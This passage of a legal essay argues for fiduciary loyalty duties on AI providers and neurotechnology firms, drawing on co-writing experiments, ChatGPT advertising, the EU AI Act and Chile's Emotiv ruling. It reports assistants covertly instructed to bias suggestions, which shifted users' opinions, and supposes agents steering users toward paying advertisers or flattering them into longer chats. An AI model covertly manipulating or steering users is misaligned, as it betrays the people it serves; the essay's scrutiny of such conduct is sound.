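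For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. The researchers had split these writers into two groups and given the model hidden instructions to argue that social media was good for society when assisting one group and bad when assisting the other.

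Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of this, since the people who finished fastest were the most affected. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the task, ample time to write five sentences, wrote noticeably more in favour of the assistant's position.

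The participants then answered a survey about their own views. In the group with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The average shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which researchers conventionally call small. Few people noticed the bias. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called it balanced and reasonable.

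One weakness of the study is that it could not measure how far any one person's opinion shifted, because Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand. They worried that stating a view would commit people to it. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned.

Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, fixed this in a larger study published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Another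 group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of the assistant's users who accepted none of its suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards the view it favoured, and people without one did not move. The researchers warned some users beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

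It is odd that a suggestion can change the mind of someone who rejects it. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that their assistant had influenced people only through its arguments, because the influence was visible from the first sentence and did not build up. One theory is that people infer what they believe from what they have just written, but that does not easily explain the effect on people who accepted no suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people engage with an opinionated assistant's ideas, suggests another explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant had selected. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its account fits the woman who booked the restaurant. She found nothing wrong with the restaurant the assistant suggested, but she never considered the ones it left out.

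The failed warnings matter legally because a fiduciary can normally cure a conflict of interest by disclosing it and getting consent. If people who know about a bias are swayed by it anyway, disclosure doesn't protect them. This supports Richards and Hartzog's view that users should not be able to waive loyalty with a click. The evidence is limited, though, because the warnings were general and came before or after the writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning shown beside each suggestion might work better. A "paid for by" label next to the restaurant's name would be one such warning.

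### Experiments with sponsored answers

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) comes closer to the restaurant case than the co-writing studies, which dealt with political and social opinions and in which nobody had paid for the bias. Its participants completed tasks with a chatbot that could work personalised product placements into its answers. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Only 35% felt able to tell when a chatbot was advertising to them. Almost as many said they could not, and the rest said it would depend on factors such as whether they had asked for a recommendation.

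Some participants asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the products. They also trusted the answers and advertisements more, and were more influenced by them, when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect paid suggestions to become easier to resist as models improve.

None of this shows how long the effects last. The co-writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single short task, so the shift might fade within a day or grow with daily use. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly biased to find out what was possible. A company with a reputation to protect would probably be subtler, which might weaken the effect or make it harder to detect. The models in these experiments are also years behind the ones people now use.

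Evidence from real products is scarce, and much of it comes from companies that measure advertising. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) includes early figures from two such companies. One reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its paid search advertising. The other reported that new customers made 67% of the extra purchases that ChatGPT advertisements brought to Dose, a wellness brand. These figures suggest that the advertisements increase sales, but they don't measure whether the buyers were well served.

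### What ChatGPT's advertising does and promises

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83 and reported 20,000 advertisers in late August. At the end of August, advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

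OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that a labelled advertisement may appear below an answer. ChatGPT shows these advertisements to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not to people on more expensive plans. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

The system that picks the advertisement is separate from the one that writes the answer, but it still has to process the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a second language model that interprets the chat and nominates advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system works out what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions. If the user has left personalisation on, it can draw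 on past chats and on what ChatGPT has stored about them. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

Before it launched advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not influence answers. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it, and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, keep advertisements out of conversations about a user's own health problems, grief, loneliness or serious money trouble, and out of conversations in which someone shows an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

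If the woman writing to her sister had been using ChatGPT under OpenAI's published rules, the restaurant chain's name would have appeared in a labelled box below the suggested message. She would have known that someone had paid for it, and she could have ignored it. The rules therefore forbid the worst feature of the restaurant case, a hidden payment for words inside her own sentence.

### How the advertising compares with a fiduciary's rules

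Unlike the car dealer's commission, a labelled advertisement is not a secret profit. The label does not show how much the advertiser paid, but that matters less when the payment buys a box beside the advice rather than the advice itself. A user who knows she can turn off personalised advertising and leaves it on has arguably given the informed consent that a fiduciary would need.

*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) examines the privacy policy that OpenAI published for the European Union in August. Under the policy, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised advertisements. For generic ones, which draw on the current chat, it relies on its "legitimate interest", a ground in EU data protection law that does not require the user's permission. A fiduciary could not rely on its own interest in this way and would have to ask permission before earning money from what someone had just confided to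 it.

The no-conflict rule is more demanding because it applies to temptation even if nobody gives in to it. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he should replace his slow laptop. If the answer is to add memory instead, the conversation may end there, but if the answer is to buy a new one, he will probably ask which, and laptop makers will bid to appear under the reply. The company earns more from the second answer, even though no advertiser has influenced either one. Separating the advertising system from the answering system does not remove this conflict, because the same company trains and profits from both.

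OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT's answers depend on what is most helpful to the user would protect users if kept. There is no evidence that the company has trained ChatGPT to steer people towards shopping. But users can't check whether it has, and neither can anyone else outside the company without access to how it trains its models. Outside research on ChatGPT's advertisements is only beginning. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the advertisements, not whether they affect the answers.

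The promises are also easy to change. In February, OpenAI told users in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that when several advertisers were eligible, it would first show the advertisement most relevant to the chat. By October, it said it considered both relevance and advertisers' bids. Approved advertisers in the United States may also now promote some health and financial products and services, including health insurance, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

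Each change may have been reasonable, and OpenAI had described the February arrangement as a test. Still, a trustee would need the beneficiaries' informed consent to loosen the terms of a trust in its own favour, whereas OpenAI could change its terms by editing a web page. Consumer protection law can punish a company for false statements about its advertising, but it does much less to stop the company from truthfully announcing less generous terms.

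In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This agent resembles the wine waiter in *Hopcraft*, since the customer can see whose interests each serves. But a person who has spent an hour taking ChatGPT's advice may extend that trust to the advertiser's agent in the same app. OpenAI bans advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, which should help.

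### Whether some assistants are already fiduciaries

The comparison so far has assumed a duty that no court has imposed on OpenAI. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the Duke law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched features that let their chatbots analyse a person's medical records and give personalised advice.

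In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks argues that courts could change this without waiting for legislation. He thinks Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because social networks lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and the kind of vulnerability that comes with a client's trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and Marks thinks these systems cultivate the missing features.

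Marks's most original claim is that an AI system can create the duty by what it says. Unlike an ordinary tool, a chatbot can tell a lonely user that it understands him and wants only what is best for him. Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. If these amount to an invitation to trust, the company that deployed the system would owe users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on. The duty of loyalty would rule out kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and the company could not disclaim it in its standard terms of service.

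This theory fits *Hopcraft* better than Balkin's does. The UK judges' test of an undertaking is objective, so a company could give one through its product without intending to. The company would probably object that a chatbot's sentences are not the company's promises. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument in 2024, in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, and held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about fares. But that case was about wrong information, and a duty of loyalty would go much further. English judges may not infer such a duty from a chatbot's friendly tone, since the judges in *Hopcraft* would not infer one from a car dealer's offer to find a loan.

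OpenAI's promises may be better evidence of an undertaking than anything ChatGPT says about itself. OpenAI told users that they need to trust that answers are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising." The car dealer made no such promise to Mr Johnson. A court could read OpenAI's statement as an undertaking about the answers only, in which case the duty would not cover the labelled advertisements below them.

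Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar position by considering how chatbots are designed. He argues that a company that makes its software behave like a human adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. He would require disclosure wherever a reasonable person would consider the system compromised by its maker's ownership, finances or politics. For example, a chatbot whose maker had taken money from payday lenders would have to say so before advising anyone on a small-business loan. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, might have to remind people who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. If a conflict were serious enough, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why.

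Both theories depend on a system that presents itself as someone to trust, which the writing assistant does not do. It has no name or personality, and it suggests text in grey that the user can accept or ignore. Jakesch and colleagues presented their assistant as a support tool with no persona, and it still shifted people's opinions. A legal test based on human-like behaviour would therefore cover an affectionate companion app but could miss the autocomplete in an email program, where the user has less time to reflect. The same gap would affect speech implants, which also use language models to predict words. A company could also escape the duty by making its product less human-like. To cover such systems, a legislature would have to base the duty on how they enter the user's thinking.

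### Bob's dishwasher

The argument for loyalty is simpler when an AI system carries out a task on the user's behalf. In April 2025, Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests consumer products, held a workshop on such systems with researchers at Stanford. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a man called Bob who asks his AI agent to find the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent recommends the machine that best meets Bob's criteria. If the agent is disloyal, it favours the manufacturer that pays the agent's provider the highest commission, and Bob may end up with a worse or more expensive dishwasher.

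A person who agreed to choose and buy a dishwasher for Bob would legally be his agent, and agents are among the standard examples of fiduciaries. Bob has also delegated a defined task, so a court would not have to decide what loyalty requires across his whole life. But the provider writes the contract. Diana Stern, a lawyer who took part in the workshop, said a provider could accept a fiduciary's duties, take on limited duties set out in a contract, or supply the technology and leave all the risk with Bob. Some providers already take the last approach in their terms of service. Consumer Reports suggests that loyalty could become a selling point. That is possible, but Bob would need some way to tell whether an agent advertised as loyal actually is.

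The workshop therefore discussed independent audits and simulations. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from an American law firm, warns that loyalty is harder than accuracy to audit by reviewing outcomes. A single recommendation reveals little, since the dishwasher that pays the highest commission might also be the best one. But an auditor could give a software agent Bob's request a thousand times and change only which manufacturer pays the commission, a test that would be impossible with a human salesman. If the recommendations shifted toward whichever manufacturer was paying, the auditor could conclude that the agent was disloyal without having to decide which dishwasher was best.

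The same test would work on the assistant that suggested the restaurant, even though there is no way to find out what the woman would otherwise have written. The test requires access to the real system and to the provider's commercial arrangements, which a company is unlikely to volunteer, so a law that imposed loyalty on AI agents would need to give regulators that access. The test would also miss the conflict in the laptop example, because the company gains from the kind of answer it gives rather than from favouring one advertiser.

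### Tools and companies

Erickson argues that the company behind ChatGPT, not the software, would owe users the duty of loyalty. Fiduciary law already treats an asset manager that uses software to pick shares this way. The objection that ChatGPT is a tool, and so cannot owe anyone loyalty, would be serious only if someone proposed to make the program itself liable.

It is harder to say which company should owe the duty, because the firm that deals with the user often builds its product on another firm's model. Marks places the duty on the firm that deploys the system. ZwillGen suggests that developers who sell AI systems as substitutes for lawyers or doctors could owe it too, since their training choices can tilt a recommendation before a client ever uses the system. The essay cites ERISA, the American statute on workplace pensions and benefits. Under ERISA, a firm is a fiduciary to the extent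 that it exercises discretion over a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, whatever its title or its contracts with individual savers. A law for AI systems could likewise bind whichever firm controls the part of the system where the conflict arises.

The essay also explains why the law on defective products is a poor substitute. The test under that law is whether a product is safe and works as designed. An agent that reliably steers Bob to the manufacturer that pays the highest commission may be safe and work exactly as its maker intended.

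### Loyalty without paternalism

A more troubling objection is that a loyal assistant would be paternalistic. If the provider must serve users' best interests, its chatbot might refuse to help someone choose a vape because vaping is bad for him. Erickson thinks a loyal chatbot should provide the information, perhaps with a warning, and refuse only egregious requests. He suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it falls on other people. He also wants chatbots to gently challenge users' impulses and to respond differently when users show signs of distress.

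But the paternalism comes from the duty to pursue the user's best interests, and a legislature can impose the no-conflict and no-profit rules without that duty. A provider can follow those rules without knowing what is good for anyone. If a man asks which vape is best, the provider can answer him, but it cannot take a manufacturer's money to influence the answer. This narrower duty gives him more control over his choices because it removes an influence he did not ask for.

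The narrower duty would not stop a chatbot from flattering a user into a bad decision if the provider gained nothing from it, nor would it cover accidental bias. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can be opinionated without anyone having intended it, and users would still be swayed. Accidental bias falls under the duty of care, which could require a provider to test for it and correct it. But a provider would be disloyal if it found that a bias was profitable and kept it for that reason.

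Flattery that keeps people talking is harder to classify. A provider that charges by usage or sells advertising gains from every extra message, so training a chatbot to prolong conversations can be disloyal even if users enjoy them. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, but a duty of loyalty would make that commitment binding on both OpenAI and its competitors. Shareholders' interests would be no more of a legal obstacle here than they were for Facebook.

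### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

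Most of the cases above would not meet all the conditions of the ban. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A hidden payment for the restaurant suggestion might count as deceptive, but a user who still got a decent dinner was not significantly harmed. Bob probably wasn't significantly harmed by getting a slightly worse dishwasher either. The Act's recitals add that ordinary commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws.

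The ban also fits poorly with the opinion shifts in the co-writing experiments. The users were unaware of the influence, which is the kind of case the Act was written for, but a change of opinion is not yet a decision. A regulator would have a better case against an assistant that covertly pushed millions of voters towards one side before an election, because the Act also covers harm to groups.

Even where the Act's ban on manipulation applies, fines go to the authorities, and the Act does not entitle users to the profit a provider made by manipulating them. A duty of loyalty would let users claim that profit without proving harm. According to the Act's recitals, brain-computer interfaces could make subliminal manipulation easier, but the ban requires the same proof of significant harm for them, and that proof may be even harder to obtain.

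## Chile's brain-activity clause and the Emotiv headset ruling

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Less than two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a user's brain recordings, although he had not shown that the company had harmed him. A duty of loyalty does not depend on proof of harm either, so the Chilean approach might give users some of the same protection without using that term.

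### The wording of the clause

The amendment, Law 21.383, adds a paragraph to article 19 number 1 of the constitution, which already protected life and physical and mental integrity. In an English translation, Official Journal of the Republic of Chile's *Law No. 21.383* (2021), the paragraph provides that scientific and technological development "will be at the service of people" and will respect life and integrity. It also provides that the law will set conditions and restrictions on the use of technology and "must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information from it." The translation refers to use "by people", but the Spanish text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), has "en las personas", meaning use on people, which better describes how a headset maker uses technology.

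A headset measures brain activity. The information from that activity includes the recording and, on a natural reading, anything software infers from it, such as a stress or attention score. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the clause's wording covers much more than the raw electrical signal but does not settle how far the protection extends once software has turned the signal into a score or a profile.

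The clause requires Congress to legislate. It does not set out any duty that a company owes to a user, or what happens if it breaks one. But Chileans can bring a "protection action", in which they ask an appeal court for urgent help when someone unlawfully violates or threatens certain constitutional rights, including the right to physical and mental integrity.

Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a senator, had begun working on the reform in 2019 with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. Yuste founded the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for "neurorights", legal rights that protect the brain and the mind. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) lists five of them in the original proposal: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection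 from biased algorithms. Congress found words such as "mind" and "thoughts" hard to define and settled for the general paragraph. No member of either house voted against it, which Belisario and colleagues take as a sign that nobody had debated it properly. The final text omits the right to free will, which would probably have been the most useful of the five against a company that steers its users.

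### What Girardi bought and what he objected to

Girardi tested the clause himself. He ordered an Insight headset from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it on 21 March 2022. The judgment, Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), describes a wireless headband whose sensors pick up the brain's electrical activity and produce data on the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. To use it, Girardi had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and install its software, and he accepted the company's terms at both steps. He chose the free licence, but only the paid "PRO" licence allowed users to export their recordings, so he could not download the brain data that Emotiv held.

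He complained that hackers might steal his data, that someone might work out whose it was, and that Emotiv might sell it or reuse it without permission, but he did not claim that any of this had already happened to him. He also relied on Chile's 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, which requires companies to take care of personal data and lets people have it deleted. He said Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user had closed the account. He asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so, and delete his data immediately.

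Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to all of this. It said it sold the Insight to researchers and to people who wanted to measure themselves, not as a medical device. It called the risks he raised hypothetical and common to any online service. It also said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but had never asked to and had not answered its emails about it. Emotiv said the research data was fully anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, not personal data, under Chilean law.

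### The appeal court's refusal

The Court of Appeal of Santiago rejected Girardi's claim on 24 May 2023. Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, explains that the judges treated the dispute as one about the sale of goods. In their view, the contract bound both sides and Girardi had consented at every stage. A protection action also requires a current, specific and serious threat, and he had described his risks only in the abstract. The judges found no evidence that Emotiv had been careless or had refused to delete anything.

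They nevertheless ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to. Girardi lost his constitutional case but won the deletion of his data, the remedy that later made the Supreme Court's ruling famous.

For the appeal court, it was enough that Girardi had accepted Emotiv's terms. A court applying a duty of loyalty would have looked at his consent more sceptically, asking what Emotiv stood to gain from keeping the recordings and whether Girardi knew about that when he accepted.

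### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 9 August 2023. It called the new clause a direct mandate of protection, citing a United Nations treaty on social and cultural rights and two UNESCO declarations in support. It then considered Emotiv's argument that anonymous research data could be used freely.

The judges held that Emotiv had not obtained the prior, express and informed consent required by Law 20.120, which governs scientific research on human beings. Under that law, the person must know the purpose of the research, its risks and benefits, and any alternatives, and can withdraw at any time without penalty. If the terms of the research change in more than a minor way, the researcher must ask again. Making the data anonymous afterwards does not replace this consent, and Emotiv could not infer it from what Girardi had accepted when he bought the headset.

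This passage comes closer to a duty of loyalty than anything else in the judgment, because the consent it requires is close to what a fiduciary would need. Under the Chilean rule, a company could not widen its research by editing a web page, which is how OpenAI changed its rules on advertising. But the rule applies to research, and a company can profit from brain data in many other ways.

Finally, the judges reasoned that only doctors used to measure the brain's electrical activity, and that a consumer device that does so raises problems nobody has studied. They said the relevant authority should therefore examine such a device before anyone sells it. They concluded that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. They also noted that the headset lacked a certificate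 that customs required for import.

The orders were narrower than this reasoning might suggest. The Supreme Court told the Public Health Institute and the customs authority to evaluate the Insight and make sure that its sale, use and data handling complied with the law. The court also ordered Emotiv to delete everything stored in its cloud or portals from Girardi's use of the device, but did not grant his request to make the company rewrite its privacy policy. Emotiv told a reporter for Context's *Hands off my brainwaves* that it would promptly delete his account and data. It also stopped selling in Chile until it could show that it complied with Chilean law.

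Girardi told Context that Emotiv had used his data to train an algorithm without his permission. If so, deleting the recordings would not undo that training, and Emotiv would keep any profit from the improved algorithm. A fiduciary would normally have to hand over that profit, though a court would find it hard to work out how much one man's recordings had contributed.

### The health authority's answer

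The Public Health Institute had told the appeal court that the Insight needed no authorisation. The Supreme Court later sent the matter back to the institute, which reached much the same view in a technical report completed in March 2024. According to Stanford Law School, the institute reasoned that Chile classifies a product as a medical device by its intended purpose, not by whether it records brain signals. Because Emotiv offered the Insight for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, the institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device and that it had no ordinary jurisdiction over it. A formal resolution on the headset's classification followed on 31 May.

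The Supreme Court had wanted an expert authority to examine brain-reading products before they went on sale, but the authority it chose found that this product was outside its powers, which undid much of the court's plan. Belisario and colleagues complain that the court never explained the legal basis for the institute's new role. Even a different finding might not have helped with loyalty, since medical device approval is mainly about whether a device is safe and works, not how its maker earns money from the people who wear it.

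Courts can still act after the event, as they did for Girardi, but a user who doesn't know what a company has done with her attention score is unlikely to sue. She needs someone with the power to inspect the company, and Chile has not clearly given anyone that job for headsets like the Insight.

### The bill that would put the clause into practice

Congress could fill the gap by passing Boletín 13.828-19, a 2020 bill on neurorights and neurotechnology. Context reported in 2023 that the bill would penalize companies that violate mental privacy. According to Belisario and colleagues, it would also require strict and specific informed consent and bring neurotechnology under the existing law on research with human beings.

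Their main objection is that the bill could hurt patients. It defines neurotechnology so broadly that it might cover established treatments, such as deep brain stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy, as well as monitoring patients' nervous systems during surgery. Doctors treating someone with a stroke or a severe injury often cannot obtain explicit consent first. Belisario and colleagues also cite a criticism by Ruiz and others that the bill would forbid brain-computer interfaces for people who cannot consent. Some of those people might need the device to communicate at all, so they could never give the consent required to have it.

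In an article accepted in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues considered the bill unlikely to be revived. By April 2026, however, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was hearing presentations on the bill, which the Senate had already passed. The committee then scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste. The bill was still before the Chamber more than five years after its introduction.

A strict consent rule would help a user less after she put on the headset than before, because a company with valid consent could still use what it learned in its own interest. To protect loyalty, the final law would also have to limit what a company may gain from its users' brain activity after they consent to being measured.

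### Whether the clause adds anything to privacy law

Pino Pino argues that the world's first neurorights ruling was not about neurorights, because the Supreme Court quoted the new clause but never interpreted it or used it to decide anything. The constitution had separately protected personal data since 2018, and ordinary data protection law already gave Girardi a right to deletion. Emotiv had also offered to delete the data. Pino Pino criticises the judges for overlooking that Girardi, who as a doctor knew more than most customers, had agreed to the terms and then sued over a feature essential to the product.

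Belisario and colleagues regard the clause as redundant. They argue that a machine that can read thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy but does not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They would have preferred the judges to decide whether brain recordings are personal data and, if so, whether they are sensitive data, which gets stronger protection. They describe the lawsuit as theatre meant to lend legitimacy to the pending bill, and they deny that Girardi was a vulnerable consumer.

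Girardi was an unusual buyer, so we can learn little from his case about what ordinary buyers understand when they click through Emotiv's terms. But his expertise would not have defeated a claim based on loyalty. A lawyer owes loyalty even to a client who is a judge, because the duty depends on what the lawyer has undertaken to do, not on how naive the client is.

Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino give the main reply to these critics in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. They argue that data protection law deals with separate items of data, not with what a company's software can infer from them. They compare brain data with genetic data, which can reveal far more about a person than a record of one political opinion can. A brain recording that seems harmless today might also reveal much more once better software can analyse it. They also doubt that Emotiv's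 research data was anonymous. They think the company had only separated names from recordings, and it had not explained how this would stop someone from matching them up again.

The critics are right that deletion did not depend on the brain-activity clause, since the appeal court ordered it while rejecting every constitutional argument. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues concede that the Supreme Court could have protected the recordings as sensitive data under the existing law.

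The two sides are more evenly matched on derived information. The clause's wording covers it, as the reply says, but the Supreme Court did not apply that wording to any score or profile. The ruling therefore left open the legal status of some of the Insight's most commercially useful features, including performance metrics and the detection of facial expressions. Privacy law may also cover more than the reply suggests. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves note that the EU's highest court treats any information "about" a person as personal data, and an attention score stored under a user's name seems to qualify. Chile's 1999 law was weaker, but in December 2024 the country published a much stricter replacement, Law 21.719.

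The clause clearly adds constitutional status. A later Congress cannot remove the protection with an ordinary statute, and a user can invoke it even where no regulator has jurisdiction. This is valuable, but it isn't a duty of loyalty. Neither the clause nor ordinary privacy law contains a general rule against a company profiting at its users' expense from brain data it holds lawfully.

### Using a correct reading to sell

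Suppose a student wears a headset that warns her when her concentration drops. The readings are accurate and the company keeps them secure. One afternoon the software detects that she is tired and less likely to think carefully about a purchase. The company chooses that moment to offer her a year's subscription to its premium plan, and she buys it. When she set up the headset, she agreed to let the company use her brain data to "personalise" its service.

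The deletion Girardi won would do little for her. By the time she asked the company to delete the reading, she would already have paid, and the company might have deleted it itself seconds after using it to time the offer. The rule on research consent would help only if the company was running experiments on which offers work best on tired people. The health authority would presumably treat her headset as it treated the Insight.

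She could still rely on the clause. Her lawyer could argue that a device that uses its wearer's fatigue against her is not "at the service of people" and does not respect her mental integrity. It would help that the Supreme Court found a violation without proof of injury. But that violation was the sale of a product that no authority had properly examined, and the court did not consider whether a company may exploit an accurate reading. Chilean judgments also bind only in the case they decide. A sympathetic court might accept her claim, but it would be making new law.

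A duty of loyalty would make the case much easier. The company had access to the student's state of mind because she wanted help with her work, and it used that access to sell her something. Under the no-profit rule, it would have to give up what it earned from the sale unless it had first told her, in terms she could understand, that it would time its offers to her fatigue. The company could not defend itself by showing that the headset was accurate, since a more accurate reading would only help it time its offers better.

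The test that could expose a disloyal shopping agent would also work here. An investigator could feed recordings from alert and tired wearers into the software and see whether the offers changed. But an order to delete one user's data does not give anyone the access needed to run this test.

Some commercial uses of brain signals would not be disloyal. Context reported that Emotiv partnered with the cosmetics company L'Oréal in 2022 to match scents to customers' brain activity. A shopper who puts on a headset to choose a perfume can see that someone wants to sell her one, whereas the student believes the headset serves her interests and would see nothing on its screen to suggest otherwise.

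### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that addresses the student's problem more directly than the Chilean ruling does. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* reports that the Recommendation calls on governments to make laws against harmful uses of neurotechnology, including manipulation, coercive control and unlawful surveillance. It also warns that consent may mean little in workplaces and commercial settings, where one side has much more power than the other.

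The Recommendation still relies heavily on informed consent. Stanford Law School's essay questions whether that can work when software infers mental states that users may not understand or control. The student agreed to personalisation, but she could hardly have guessed that it would include an estimate of when she was easiest to sell to. A general rule against manipulation might protect her, but governments would have to decide whether an honest offer at a well-chosen moment counts as manipulation. The no-conflict rule avoids that question because it depends on the company's interest in the sale.

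UNESCO's Recommendation is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations or enforceable prohibitions, so the student could not sue under it. It could still influence a court. The Chilean judges in Girardi's case cited two UNESCO declarations that were not treaties either, and a judge in Santiago could cite the Recommendation's position on manipulation in the same way. The company's duty and the student's remedy would still have to come from Chilean law.

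## Colorado's neural data law and the states that followed

American states have protected brain data by adding it to existing privacy statutes, whereas Chile amended its constitution. Colorado was the first state to do so, with House Bill 24-1058. The bill passed the House by 61 votes to 1 and the Senate by 34 to 0, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, and took effect on 7 August 2024. The foundation worked on the laws in Colorado, California and Montana. At least five more states had followed Colorado by September 2026.

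### What Colorado's legislators found

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) begins with findings, one of which is that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information." Unlike a client deciding what to tell her lawyer, a person wearing a headset can't choose which signals her brain gives off. The legislators added that people who consent to a narrow use are unlikely to know how much they are sharing or what future software could extract from it. A device may also collect facts about its wearer that she doesn't know herself.

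This resembles the incomplete contract that economists use to explain fiduciary duties. But Colorado's legislators put neural data into a category that companies need consent to use, rather than imposing a duty of loyalty, even though they had just found that people who consent seldom understand what they are giving away.

They also found that brain-reading devices sold outside medicine generally operate without data protection standards. A 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation, *Safeguarding Brain Data*, supports this finding. The foundation reviewed the published policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to consumers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarises the results in *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). Twenty-nine of the companies appeared to allow access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. Although 73% had a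 privacy policy on their website that covered the products, 60% told users nothing specifically about neural data. Because the foundation examined only documents, its figures cover what the companies' terms left them free to do and don't show how they actually handled the data. The foundation also campaigns for neural data laws, so it had an interest in the result, though anyone can check the published policies.

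### The identification condition

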